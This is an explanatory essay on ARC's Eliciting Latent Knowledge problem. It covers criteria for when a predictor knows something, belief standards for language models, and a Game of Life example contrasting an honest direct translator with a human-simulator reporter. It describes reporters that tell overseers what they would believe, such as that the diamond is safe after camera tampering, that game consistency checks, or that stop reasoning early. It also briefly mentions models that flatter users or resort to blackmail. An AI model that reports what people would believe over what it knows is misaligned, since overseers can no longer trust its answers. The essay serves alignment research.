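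Only the predictor that understood the plan has the last sign, because its tampering feature contributed to its forecast. Suppose someone switches off that feature in both predictors. The one that understood the plan now predicts a theft in plain view. If its probability for footage of the diamond falls to 0.05, its real loss rises to 3.0. The lucky predictor's forecast and loss stay the same, because it wasn't predicting tampering before.

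### Why the list isn't a definition

ARC doesn't require a case to show every sign. The question about the diamond doesn't show the last one under any natural counterfactual. But if the predictor's computation tracks the diamond out of the building and into the thief's car, most people would still say it knows the diamond is gone.

ARC doesn't treat the full list as sufficient either. It can imagine a breaker presenting a case that has all the signs, but where the model intuitively still didn't know the answer. The builder would then try to argue convincingly that the model didn't know. ARC says it doesn't know how to define these signs or test for them in an arbitrary situation. It claims only that an example that unambiguously shows all of them is compelling evidence against a training method.

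A definition of knowledge would have to settle every case, including those in which the model doesn't know. The breaker can use the list of signs only to argue that a method fails, and the absence of a sign doesn't show that the method works.

This is a much easier standard to meet. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, Flint (2021) asks what it means, in physical terms, for knowledge to build up in a region of the world. He argues that knowledge isn't just resemblance between a map and its territory, mutual information (how much one thing reveals about another), digital abstraction layers or effects on action. If knowledge were mutual information, a camera that never stopped recording would know more than a person. If it required action, a ship's crew who mapped a coastline and sank on the way home would have known nothing about the coast.

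ARC's list also relies on correlation and use, so the camera and the ship would be counterexamples if it were a definition, but they don't undermine it as a list of signs. The breaker just has to pick a story in which the predictor does more than record the information and actually uses it.

Someone could object that the list works as a definition anyway. If breakers win exactly when they can show that the predictor meets every item on the list, then in practice "knows" means "meets every item", and calling the items informal only makes them harder to criticise. The wording is also loose enough for a breaker to decide on a verdict first and then find a counterfactual that supports it, as with the prankster.

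The first half of this objection is wrong about the rules. When the list and people's judgement of a case disagree, ARC goes with their judgement, so a breaker can win without meeting every item on the list, and a builder can win even if the breaker meets all of them.

The second half is more serious, because a loose list that human judgement can override can't do much to restrain a breaker who sees knowledge everywhere. The restraint comes from other people, who have to agree with the breaker after hearing the whole story. If they don't, the breaker has only a borderline case.

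### Conditions for belief in language models

Researchers who study a real model can't make up a story about its internal computation, so they need criteria for what to look for in it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein chose the conditions partly to match the role of belief in philosophical theories, and partly so that a representation that meets them would be useful to people studying the model.

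**Accuracy** means that what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true on questions where they expect the model to have true beliefs. If beliefs help explain why a model performs well, many of them should be true. Similarly, someone interpreting a stranger's language would start with simple topics, such as whether it's raining, before moving on to harder ones, such as monetary policy.

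Researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where truth coincides with other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes developed by Azaria and Mitchell, which were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts. When they added sentences with negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to 40–60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes from results like these that such probes probably find a property that merely correlates with truth in the training sets, though a successful probe still shows that the network carries some information about truth. The human simulator would do very well on this condition, because it gives the right answer to everything people can check.

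**Coherence** means that the decoded beliefs should fit together. If the method decodes a strong belief that Paris is in France, it should decode a strong disbelief that Paris isn't in France, and rephrasing a sentence shouldn't change the result. The method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but it must be one or the other.

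But many things other than the predictor's beliefs are coherent. The person the human simulator imitates could have perfectly coherent beliefs and still be wrong about the diamond.

**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method should work for cities, numbers and everything else. This would be especially valuable for ELK, because people could calibrate a decoder on subjects they understand and then apply it to those they don't. The evidence was discouraging when the paper came out. The paper cites Marks and Tegmark, who found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were phrased negatively. ARC has no similar sign. Its predictor could know where both the diamond and the guard are, even if it stored the two locations in different ways.

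**Use** means that the model should rely on the representation as a belief when producing its output. This is close to ARC's requirement that a feature should cause the lower loss, but here researchers test for it by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Suppose they push the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then ask the model what to take on a walk in the rain. If it used to recommend an umbrella and now recommends a newspaper, it was probably using the representation as a belief.

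The same test is easier for grammar. If researchers change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" after it instead of "are". It's harder to say what a model should do after a change in its beliefs, because that also depends on what it is trying to do. True beliefs help both honest and deceptive models, which behave very differently. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four conditions to representations of emotion and finds the strongest evidence for the use condition, since changing these representations alters how often models flatter users or resort to blackmail. The accuracy condition has no direct counterpart for emotions, because they aren't true or false.

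None of the four conditions serves the same purpose as ARC's last sign. They assess a representation over many sentences, so a representation that scores well on all four could still be wrong about tonight's theft. A predictor might also know about the theft without meeting the conditions, through a feature that no uniform decoder would find. Herrmann and Levinstein say that if a model has no representation that meets their conditions, describing the model as having beliefs probably isn't very useful, but ARC's list doesn't support a negative conclusion like that.

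They looked inside the model because they thought its behaviour gave them too little evidence. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) still uses a behavioural test. If a model acts as if it holds a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict its responses to many different questions. The paper applies this test to screening for kidney disease, Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) and forecasting the results of social science experiments. It finds that the probabilities models state are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models.

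Such a test could mislead us about the SmartVault. The human simulator's answers and the forecast footage all fit the belief that the diamond is safe. Someone who saw only these outputs could predict them very well by attributing that belief to the system, even though the predictor had worked out that the diamond was gone.

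## Writing out a complete case in the Game of Life

In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues write down the predictor's variables and the people's for a world so simple that a few lines of pseudocode describe it. The SmartVault stories leave these variables out, and the breaker just asserts that the predictor has worked out what happened to the diamond. Christiano and colleagues want to show that their arguments still hold when made precise, and they say that this example is unusually precise.

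The world is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of square cells that are each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, and all the cells update together at each step:

- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1000-by-1000 square, not the individual cells. They don't know Conway's rules, and they explain the counts with a list of objects.

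| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks randomly | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays to it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays to it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers between sizes | Active decays to it on 1% of steps |
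| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits one on 2% of steps |
| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column | Active emits one on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for counts that people find confusing. People's physics is crude, but it works. For example, they can predict that a D at (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

The predictor has learned Conway's rules. It starts with a probability for every possible history of the grid, where a history gives the state of every cell at every step. When it receives counts, it discards the histories that would have produced different counts and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. To forecast, it draws one of the remaining histories and reads off the later counts.

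People reason in the same way, but about histories of objects. (The pseudocode for their reasoning starts from the predictor's probabilities, which looks like a slip, because the appendix also gives people probabilities of their own.)

### Two reporters, two answers

To keep things simple, every question has the form "What is the probability that this location contains this object at this time?" The direct translator answers it in three steps:

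1. Look up the pattern of cells that corresponds to the object.
2. Go through the predictor's histories and check whether each one has that pattern at that place and time.
3. Add up the probabilities of the histories that do.

The human simulator never looks for the pattern:

1. Go through the same histories and work out the counts that each would produce.
2. For each set of counts, work out how likely people who saw them would think it is that the object is there.
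3. Average these human probabilities, weighting each history by the predictor's probability for it.

Let p(h) be the predictor's probability for history h, and let c(h) be the counts that h produces. Let I(h) be 1 if the object's pattern appears in h and 0 otherwise, and let q(c) be the probability people would assign to the object being present after seeing counts c. The direct translator computes Σ p(h) I(h), and the human simulator computes Σ p(h) q(c(h)).

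Here is a small example with invented numbers. One square has shown a count of five for 100 steps, and somebody asks whether it contains a D at step 100. At least two patterns would produce these counts:

```
Glider     Boat
. O .      O O .
. . O      O . O
O O O      . O .
```

The glider is the pattern people call D. It always has five live cells, and every four steps it reappears one cell further along a diagonal. In 100 steps it moves 25 cells, so it would still be in the square unless it started near the edge. The boat never changes, because each of its live cells has two or three live neighbours and no dead cell near it has exactly three.

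Suppose the predictor knows what a recent collision in this square tends to leave behind, and gives the boat a probability of 0.8 and the glider 0.2. Before seeing any counts, people gave a probability of 0.09 to a D in the square, 0.01 to a Stable object of five cells, and 0.90 to possibilities that don't fit a steady count of five. They discard the last group and rescale, which leaves 0.9 for D and 0.1 for Stable.

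| What the history contains | Predictor's probability | Is the D pattern there? | People's probability of a D, given the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 0.8 | No (0) | 0.9 |
| Glider | 0.2 | Yes (1) | 0.9 |
| Reporter's answer | | Direct translator: 0.2 | Human simulator: 0.9 |

The human simulator would still answer 0.9 if the predictor were 99.9% sure of the boat, because both histories produce the same counts.

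The human simulator's answer is wrong in people's own terms, since a D moves and a boat doesn't. If people kept watching, they would see a glider leave the square within about 4,000 steps, while a boat would stay. They already have a correct word for the boat, "Stable". The reporters still disagree if they answer for a single history drawn from the predictor's list. For a history with the boat, the direct translator reports no D, while the human simulator still gives a D probability 0.9.

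### Where the certainty comes from

This predictor's whole state is a list of histories with probabilities, so nobody needs to infer what it knows from the signs in the previous section. It puts 0.8 of the probability on a history without a glider. It also makes its forecasts from this list, so the difference between the boat and the glider will affect what it predicts for later steps.

But this is certain only because ARC stipulated that the predictor stores complete histories, that each familiar object matches a precise pattern of cells, and that the breaker can consult the table connecting them. A trained network doesn't come with a labelled list of histories, and nobody has a table showing which of its parts correspond to diamonds. The case can show that a training method would select the wrong reporter for a predictor like this one. It doesn't help anyone find out what an existing network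 knows, and Christiano and colleagues don't use it for that.

The predictor couldn't literally exist, because a single square has a million cells and so 2^1,000,000 possible starting arrangements, far too many for any computer to list. This matters because the breaker's situations have to be physically possible. ARC says that, for predictors of this general kind, listing every possibility is a simplification and approximate inference would be more realistic. The example still works with approximate inference. If the predictor sampled a few thousand likely histories instead of listing them all, about 80% of those sampled would contain the boat.

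### Penalising complicated reporters

The builder can now propose adding a penalty to the training loss. If the labels contain no mistakes, both reporters fit them equally well, so training should favour whichever has the lower penalty.

One option is to penalise complexity. The penalty in ARC's pseudocode is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the reporter's parameters, though ARC expects other measures of complexity to fail in the same way. The idea is appealing because the human simulator has to contain everything people believe about how the world works and a way of reasoning with those beliefs, while the direct translator only has to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor. The builder could increase the direct translator's advantage by training a reporter that answers only questions about D.

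The Game of Life makes it possible to compare the complexity of the direct translator and the human simulator. Both reporters need some simple machinery, such as a way to check whether a pattern is at a location, and the appendix assumes that this adds little complexity. The remaining complexity comes from the direct translator's table of cell patterns and the human simulator's model of how objects behave.

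Now suppose the objects are larger, so that D still glides diagonally but has n cells instead of five. The direct translator's table has to record the whole pattern, so its length grows in proportion to n. In people's model, the main change is that the entry "5" becomes "n", which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For an object of a million cells, that is about 20 bits, while the pattern might take a million. The appendix claims only that the human model grows more slowly than n, but this still makes the direct translator the more complicated reporter once the objects are large enough, so the penalty then favours the human simulator.

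This argument depends on two assumptions about the objects:

- Some very large patterns behave simply enough for people to describe them in a few words.
- These patterns have no short description. If D were a small tile repeated many times, the table could store the tile and the number of repetitions.

The appendix doesn't discuss the second assumption, but it seems acceptable for a worst-case argument, because the breaker can choose an irregular pattern.

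The same argument applies outside the Game of Life. Suppose a reporter has to say how many people are in a room. If the predictor reasons about rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, the translation may become longer each time, while the human simulator stays the same. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't very realistic and that the progression can't continue forever, since the physical world has finite complexity. They add that the translation could already be quite complex for existing networks.

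A real predictor that forecasts human behaviour will also contain a model of people. The human simulator may be able to reuse that model, in which case it would need even less computation. ARC leaves this out because its counterexample works without it, and because a builder who prevented the reuse would still have to deal with a reporter that modelled people by itself.

### Penalising slow reporters

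The builder could penalize computation time instead. The human simulator has to run inference on the whole human model to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed about what happened.

In the Game of Life, the direct translator checks an object cell by cell, which takes time proportional to the number of cells. The human simulator has to test the counts against possible histories of objects. ARC assumes that people count cells in squares whose width grows in proportion to the objects. If objects and squares both become 100 times as wide, an object crosses as many squares as before, so people's reasoning is about as hard as before. But the object's pattern may have 10,000 times as many cells to check, so for large enough objects the direct translator is slower than the human simulator.

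The human simulator would be extremely slow as written in the pseudocode, because it goes through every possible history of objects for every set of counts. This only makes the crossing point come later, since the argument is about how the two amounts of computation grow.

The other assumptions matter more. ARC assumes that extracting the counts from a history takes little computation, but it requires counting the cells, and a larger square has more of them. The human simulator avoids this work only if it reuses counts that the predictor has already computed for its forecast. ARC also assumes that the direct translator must check every cell in the pattern. A translator that checked a random sample of a thousand cells would be much faster and would usually be right, but it could mistake something built to resemble a D in most of its cells for a D.

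ARC is less confident here than it is about complexity. Outside the Game of Life, the counterexample requires that reasoning within the human model isn't too hard. Exact reasoning would be too hard, because the world contains problems like working out an encrypted message from its ciphertext. But the hardest problems may not help tell the reporters apart, since the predictor can't decrypt the message either. The builder would need training cases that are hard for anyone who reasons from the observations but easy for a reporter that reads the predictor's results. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out such a dataset, and they say this counterexample offers more hope than the earlier ones. They would be happy even if honesty were only a useful strategy within the best reporter, which would then contain a direct translator.

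### The other proposals

The table lists the other main proposals in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. The last column shows whether the predictor clearly knows better than the bad reporter's answer, and where the case against the proposal is inconclusive.

| Proposal | Bad reporter | How clear is the case? |
|---|---|---|
| The person who operates the vault writes the labels | Reasons as well as it can within human concepts | The predictor plainly knows. It uses physics that people lack to forecast the result of an attack. |
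| AI assistants help people do science | Does the same with the best concepts that affordable science can produce | The predictor plainly knows if training taught it something that science couldn't discover at a similar cost. ARC finds this plausible but hasn't proved it. |
| People adopt the best predictive model that a search can find | Uses the best concepts people can still understand, because the new model has no "diamond" in it | The predictor plainly knows. People might still learn to recognise diamonds in the new model. |
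| Reporters pay for reading late stages of the predictor's computation | Stops as soon as it can tell that people will believe the diamond is safe | Open to dispute. If a robber tampers first, the reporter may answer before the predictor has worked out whether he steals anything. |
| Reporters pay if they would work with many different predictors | Memorises the predictor, checks that it is the right one, and then imitates people | The predictor plainly knows in the Game of Life. ARC says the question isn't completely settled for predictors that also have to describe people. |
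| People check answers for consistency across many inputs | Adjusts its answers to pass the checks | The predictor plainly knows. It is unclear whether a reporter can always cheat, or do so cheaply. |

In most of these rows, any doubt is about whether training would produce the bad reporter. Only the proposal about late computation leaves room to argue about what the predictor knows.

The case against AI-assisted science is that people and gradient descent learn differently. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, makes many small changes to a model's parameters to reduce its loss. People learn through arguments, experiments and hypotheses that they understand. There is no obvious reason why both methods should learn the same things with the same amount of computation. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where training a system to explain why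 a protein folds as it does could take much more computation than training one only to predict the shape. A builder could answer by proving that people can discover anything gradient descent can learn, but it isn't clear how to prove this to a breaker who keeps saying they can't.

The next proposal lets people use gradient descent to find the change to their own model of the world that would most improve their predictions. Ideally, this would add some facts about transistors without changing how the model represents diamonds. In the worst case, the best model contains nothing that people recognise, so they can use it to label only the observations themselves.

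People might still learn to understand such a model by studying it. ARC compares this to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with a renderer that shows us walking around. We might take tens of thousands of years to discover the rules ourselves, but once we had the code, we might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The builder would still have to explain how people could tell that a match was correct, which is the original problem.

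The penalty for working with many predictors relies on a translation being specific to its source. Suppose the direct translator detects a diamond by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal. If someone rearranges those variables, its answers become gibberish. The human simulator reads only the footage, so it keeps working. To avoid the penalty, the bad reporter can make one random check of the predictor before each answer and give a nonsense answer if the check fails. Memorising the predictor is easy if it has a short description. Conway's three rules can govern any number of cells, so the Game of Life is a counterexample to this proposal too.

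However, a predictor also needs probabilities for the starting arrangements. In a world like ours, these would have to include everything it knows about human psychology, which may be too much to memorise easily. ARC still doubts that this makes the proposal work, because both reporters already contain a description of how people answer questions, so either one helps to compress that part of the predictor.

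Consistency checks compare the reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose some plans for the vault repeatedly access one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, but people don't know this. For these plans, the predictor assigns a 49% probability to tampering that makes the diamond look safe and 1% to a real defence of the diamond, while people assign 1% to each. So the predictor assigns a probability of about 50% to the diamond looking safe, compared with about 2% for people.

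The direct translator reports 49% and 1%. The human simulator takes the predictor's forecast that the diamond will look safe half the time and interprets it as people would. People consider the two explanations equally likely, so it reports about 25% for each. Because either explanation alone would account for the diamond looking safe, it gives less than 1% to both being true, compared with about 6% if they were independent. This strong negative correlation is a sign that the reporter is working backwards from the observations, and people can penalise it.

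A bad reporter could look for correlations like this and adjust its answers to hide them. To adjust them in the right direction, it has to identify where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running an enormous predictor on many inputs. The breaker suggests that if the human model has N variables and the predictor has 10¹² × N, a model with only 2N variables might reveal many of the human errors with much less computation, provided a suitable model of that size exists.

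Choosing the comparisons at random during training gives the builder another reason for hope, because a bad reporter then has no information about which other answers its own must be consistent with. ARC compares this to a result in the theory of computation. Two provers who can't talk to each other can convince a weak verifier of many more things than one prover can, because coordinating a lie is so hard for them.

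### Real networks are less tidy

The Game of Life predictor is even tidier than the Bayes net predictor, so the objection that real networks are messy applies more strongly. Christiano and colleagues reply that a messy predictor will probably still use something like this kind of inference alongside its other strategies. A reporter would have to handle that part as well as the rest. They also tried other simple predictors, including some that make deductions in propositional logic, and found similar counterexamples for all of them.

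They don't expect messiness to make honest reporters easier to train, and suspect it makes them harder to train. But they think it may change how large a predictor can get before problems begin. As a caricature, they imagine a method that works on a tidy predictor with up to 10⁹ parameters. The same method might work on a messy one with up to 10¹², because most of those parameters wouldn't describe a single model in which the system does inference.

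The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks a mismatch as clean as the one in the Game of Life, where each object is one pattern of cells, is unlikely in practice, though useful for simple examples. It is much more concerned about networks that reason in ways nobody would recognise as a more or less detailed version of human concepts. Even finding the relevant information could be difficult. The grid keeps facts about a location at that location, but a predictor could also keep a list of claims in an internal language. ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022) points out that nobody could then anticipate where the predictor would store a given fact.

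The reply works if one accepts the worst-case standard, but it is less persuasive to someone who wants to know what would happen with an actual network. Both penalties fail in the Game of Life because a translation can grow without limit while the human model barely changes, and the appendix doesn't measure either penalty in a trained system. The tidiness of the case also made it easy to see what the predictor knew. In a messy network, the bad reporter might be just as likely, but the breaker would have to provide evidence of what the predictor knows. ARC expects that work on messier systems will eventually involve experiments.

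### Finding gliders without a table of patterns

The Alignment Research Center returned to the Game of Life a year later in *Finding gliders in the game of life* (Christiano, 1 December 2022), which tries to do without the table that connects objects to cells.

This time, scientists watch the grid through two sensors, A and B, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor reports whether a single cell is alive. Each fires on 0.1% of steps, so if they were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on about 0.0001% of steps. The scientists see this happen on 0.01% of steps, 100 times as often. They suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, but they don't know that it consists of five cells.

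They train a model to predict the sensor readings. Inside, it fills a grid at random with 10% live cells, simulates 1,000 steps and outputs what the sensors would show. The scientists then search for an argument that explains why the model's output contains so many of these pairs. An argument that treats all cells as independent can't explain them. A better one goes like this:

1. The starting grid has about a 0.004% chance per cell of containing a glider.
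2. There is a fairly high chance that nothing gets in its way.
3. If it is on the right diagonal, it passes A and then reaches B 100 steps later.

This predicts pairs on about 0.004% of steps, which is less than half the real rate but 40 times the rate expected by chance. When the scientists see a new pair, they can check whether the events in the argument took place. If a glider appeared and had a clear path, it caused the pair; otherwise, something else did.

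Nobody has to write down what a glider looks like, because the word refers to whatever normally causes the correlation that led the scientists to invent it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes the wider approach using the example of a diamond watched by cameras, where the aim is to tell whether the diamond stays or only appears to stay.

Some pairs could have another cause. Suppose gliders account for 99.99% of the correlation and another pattern, the acorn, accounts for the other 0.01%. The scientists require an argument to explain at least 99.9% of the correlation. An argument that leaves out acorns still meets this requirement, so they flag any pair produced by an acorn as possibly not due to a glider.

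Unfortunately, restricting the argument in a similar way could flag every new pair. Any new pair has some feature that was rare in training, such as a particular combination of live cells far away. An argument restricted to cases without that feature still explains almost all the training data but doesn't cover the new pair. ARC hopes to exclude such restrictions when the rest of the argument doesn't depend on them. It suggests two ways this might happen but hasn't established that either works.

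Another problem is unusual gliders, such as those from a glider gun, a pattern that produces gliders one after another. If there were no glider guns in training, the argument may not apply to their gliders, because it also covers how gliders normally arise. The scientists would then have a detector of anomalies, not gliders, and the Alignment Research Center says that this wouldn't solve ELK. It suggests looking for the latest event that caused both sensors to fire, which would be the glider's flight rather than its origin, but isn't sure that this will work. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained anomaly detectors of this kind for language models. Some did very well on particular tasks, but none was effective across all models and tasks.

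The two versions of the case also differ on some answers. In the 2021 version, five cells in the right arrangement are a D, wherever they came from. In the 2022 version, their origin can matter. According to the post, even a perfect atomic replica of a strawberry wouldn't count as a strawberry, because its properties occur together for an unusual reason. Christiano writes that he first thought this was a bug but later became convinced that it was right. The boat isn't a glider in either version, so a breaker who relied on the boat in 2021 could still use it after ARC changed its view on replicas.

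## Answering the objection that the predictor did not really know

A builder can accept the breaker's whole story and still deny that it shows a failure. For example, the builder may agree that a thief swapped the diamond for glass and that the reporter said the diamond was safe, but argue that the predictor never really knew about the swap. Christiano and colleagues then let the builder ask for more detail, and the breaker has three ways to respond.

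One way to answer the objection is to add detail to the story. We can leave out facts such as who is president, because they have no bearing on whether a training method works, but we can always add more detail about the predictor. Perhaps glass glints differently from diamond in a way that no person watching would notice, and the predictor gets the glint right because it has a variable for what the object on the pedestal is made of. Swapping the diamond for glass now affects the predictor's loss, and it's hard to maintain that the predictor knew nothing about the swap.

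The breaker can also change the case, for example by asking about the camera instead of the diamond. This is fair because the players are judging a training method, and any clear failure counts against it.

If neither works, the breaker has to withdraw the case and look for another, which costs them very little.

### Who has to prove what

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) seems to place the burden of proof on both players. Under the original rules, the breaker has to argue that the answer was plainly wrong and that the model knew it. But in ARC's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the builder has to show that a given concern is impossible.

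These rules are compatible because they cover different questions. The builder has to show that the situation the breaker describes can't arise, or that training wouldn't produce the bad reporter in it. The breaker has to show that the reporter's answer in that situation would be a failure.

If the builder objects that the predictor in the breaker's story hasn't worked something out, the breaker has to answer, because the objection is about the story. The similar-sounding objection that no real predictor would ever work it out doesn't help the builder, because it is about what is likely.

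Cotra explained the first half of this in the comments under the Alignment Research Center's announcement, after someone asked why it was reasonable to assume that people reason with a Bayes net. She replied that the builder can't dismiss either such people or a predictor of this kind as unrealistic. If the builder found a method that worked for such people, the breaker could then propose more complicated ones.

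People settle the second half by hearing the whole story, including any detail the builder asked for, and judging whether the predictor knew. This prevents either player from winning with a convenient definition of knowledge. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, gave an example of such a definition in the comments under his *ELK Thought Dump* (2022). Some pragmatist philosophers hold, roughly, that knowledge is whatever the scientific community eventually agrees on. A builder who adopted this view could reject every counterexample in which the predictor's knowledge goes beyond human science. But most people would say that a predictor knows about an attack if it uses unfamiliar physics to forecast the result, and ARC relies on that judgement.

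Persistent disagreement about whether the predictor knew also counts against the breaker. The weak point is the choice of judges, because ARC's researchers usually play both builder and breaker and decide who won. A small group that thinks alike may find a case clearer than outsiders would. ARC invited people to challenge its counterexamples, and several did.

### Whether the predictor means what people mean

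One commenter on ARC's announcement of a prize contest imagined two worlds. In one, people who ask "Is there a diamond in the room?" want to know whether there is a diamond. In the other, they want to know whether they believe there is one. Nobody in either world can set up a situation in which the two answers differ, so both worlds produce the same training examples. The worlds differ only in their science fiction, which describes situations where the answers do differ. The commenter asked whether the reporter has to answer appropriately in each world.

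The commenter also suggested a cautious alternative, a reporter that answers "yes" only if there is a diamond and people believe there is. This reporter would sometimes answer "no" when the diamond was there, but it would never answer "yes" when it was gone.

ARC replied that it wanted different answers in the two worlds. ARC assumed that the predictor could tell which world it was in, because it could predict how people would answer hypothetical questions about diamonds and sensors. If people couldn't distinguish the two meanings, or if the AI might not have known which one they intended, the failure would be ambiguous and wouldn't count against a method.

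One objection is that the predictor may not know where the diamond is, even if it can predict how someone would answer questions about it. Suppose someone tells the person that a robber has hacked the camera and pocketed the diamond, then asks whether the room still contains it. The predictor can predict "no" just by assuming that the person believes this story, so it only needs to know how people talk. If it reasons with a vast number of low-level variables, it may have nothing that corresponds to an answer to "Where is the diamond?"

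This works against that hypothetical, but the breaker can write a better one. Suppose a robber has hacked the camera and taken the diamond, and Ann, the owner, has seen only the footage. People would say that the diamond is not in the room but that Ann believes it is. A predictor that gets both answers right therefore treats them as answers to different questions, which deals with the two worlds.

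This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the predictor could still get both answers by imagining a reader who believes the story about Ann. The breaker has to connect the words to the predictor's own picture of the room. For example, the forecast might include a guard who opens the vault and shouts "It's gone!" To predict the shout, the predictor has to connect the empty pedestal to the word "gone". A stubborn builder could say that "gone" is connected only to what the guard thinks, but the builder would then be disputing whether the predictor understands the question, and no longer whether it knows that the pedestal is empty.

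### Facts the predictor could work out but hasn't

A predictor's internal state can determine the answer to a question even if the predictor has never computed that answer. Demski distinguished three levels of knowledge that a reporter might have to report, numbered by difficulty.

At level three, the hardest, the predictor knows whatever someone could infer from a complete record of its computation. If the predictor knows how a row of dominoes is set up, the reporter has to know how they fall. Demski thought this went too far, since the reporter would often know more than the predictor. But he saw no danger in a reporter that tells people too much.

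At level two, the predictor knows a fact if a computationally close version of the predictor could report it. Demski's example is a book that describes a very fast sorting algorithm. If you own the book, you know the algorithm in a practical sense, because you can look it up when somebody asks you to speed up a program. You wouldn't know it in this sense if your copy were encrypted.

He offered a provisional definition. A program reads the record of the predictor's computation and gives two outputs. The first says whether it can settle the question in this situation, and the second gives the answer. If the program has length K and takes time T to run, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the answer when the first output is "yes" and

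K + log T < L.

The first output lets the program decline to answer when the predictor doesn't have the information. Without it, the program would have to be right every time. The definition also can't require only that the program be right tonight, because one of two trivial programs, "always say yes" and "always say no", will be.

Even so, the definition has trouble with Demski's own example. Suppose, using made-up numbers and base-2 logarithms, that a program of 1,000 bits reads the plain book in about a million steps, or 2²⁰, for a total of 1,020. A program of the same length that breaks the encryption by trying 2¹²⁸ keys totals 1,128, although no computer could finish running it. Because time counts only through its logarithm, this infeasible search raises the total only as much as 108 extra bits of program would. A limit between 1,020 and 1,128 would separate the two books, but it would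 also exclude many facts that are easy to read off with a slightly longer program. In another loophole, which Demski himself pointed out, a program could recognise a single situation and give the right answer by rote, so every fact counts as known if L is large enough.

At level one, the predictor also has to know what it knows. Someone might believe that water is made of tiny demons and still make predictions that all agree with ordinary chemistry. A close version of this person could give the chemist's answers, so the person counts as knowing the chemistry at level two but not at level one. Demski had no idea how to formalise level one, but he thought it might be enough to prevent deception, because deceiving someone requires knowing that you could tell them the truth.

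In reply, Christiano proposed a different standard, under which a model knows a value only when it behaves differently depending on that value in order to get a lower loss. He thought this requires less of a reporter than level two, since the model must actually be using the knowledge. It is neither stricter nor looser than level one, because a model's behaviour can depend on an estimate without the model having any insight into that dependence.

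The table applies three of these standards to the vault.

| Situation | Level three | Level two | Christiano's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor has recorded how some dominoes stand but hasn't worked out whether the last one falls | Known | Known if the calculation is cheap | Not known |
| The predictor stores an encrypted note about the theft and can't read it | Known | Not known | Not known |
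| A component tracks the diamond, but the forecast ignores it | Known | Known | Not known |
| The forecast depends on the theft | Known | Known | Known |

Everyone agrees about the last row, so if someone objects that the knowledge went unused, a breaker can rewrite the story to make the forecast use the fact. Then nobody has to choose between the standards.

The choice matters more for whether a solution is possible. Demski worried that no practical method will find the right translation if it can be arbitrarily complex. Christiano answered that a reporter could grow without limit and still have, say, 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. If the predictor knows only what it uses, there is some hope that the reporter needn't be more complex than the part of the predictor in use, plus an amount that depends on how people model the world. At level three there is no such hope, because a reporter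 might have to carry out calculations that the predictor never did.

Christiano conceded that his standard wasn't well defined, and called this the main way in which ELK isn't well defined. He also noted that the situation is reversed for anyone trying to prove ELK impossible, because those arguments very often rely on murky cases in which it isn't clear that the model knows. Like the breaker, a sceptic who wants to show that no method can work would need a clear case.

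Demski kept looking for a definition anyway, because a solution might follow from it fairly easily. Christiano agreed that this was possible. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski tried out the philosopher Robert Nozick's definition, under which you know something if it's true, you believe it, you wouldn't believe it if it were false, and you would believe it if it were true.

Suppose the predictor sees someone push the first domino in a row and correctly expects the last one to fall. If somebody had reached in and held up the last domino, the predictor would still have expected it to fall. So on one reading of "if it were false", the predictor doesn't know that the last domino will fall, which seems wrong. Demski preferred to ask how often the belief and the fact occur together across the situations that actually come up. This gives the right result for the dominoes, but the builder can then argue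 about which situations to include, and a correlation during training might not last once the system is in use.

### The robber who tampers first

A builder can also object that the predictor had not yet computed the answer. This objection arises with the proposal to penalise reporters for reading late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the events that lead to the footage before it computes what the footage will show. The direct translator needs the events, while the human simulator needs the predicted footage, so the penalty should favour the direct translator.

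Now suppose the robber deals with the camera before he goes near the diamond. The predictor works through the night in order:

1. At 1:00, the robber makes the camera show a false picture of the diamond on its pedestal.
2. At 1:10, he either takes the diamond or gives up because a guard is coming.
3. In the morning, the footage still shows the diamond.

After step 1, a bad reporter can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so it stops there and answers "yes". The direct translator has to read step 2 to determine whether the robber took anything, so it uses more computation.

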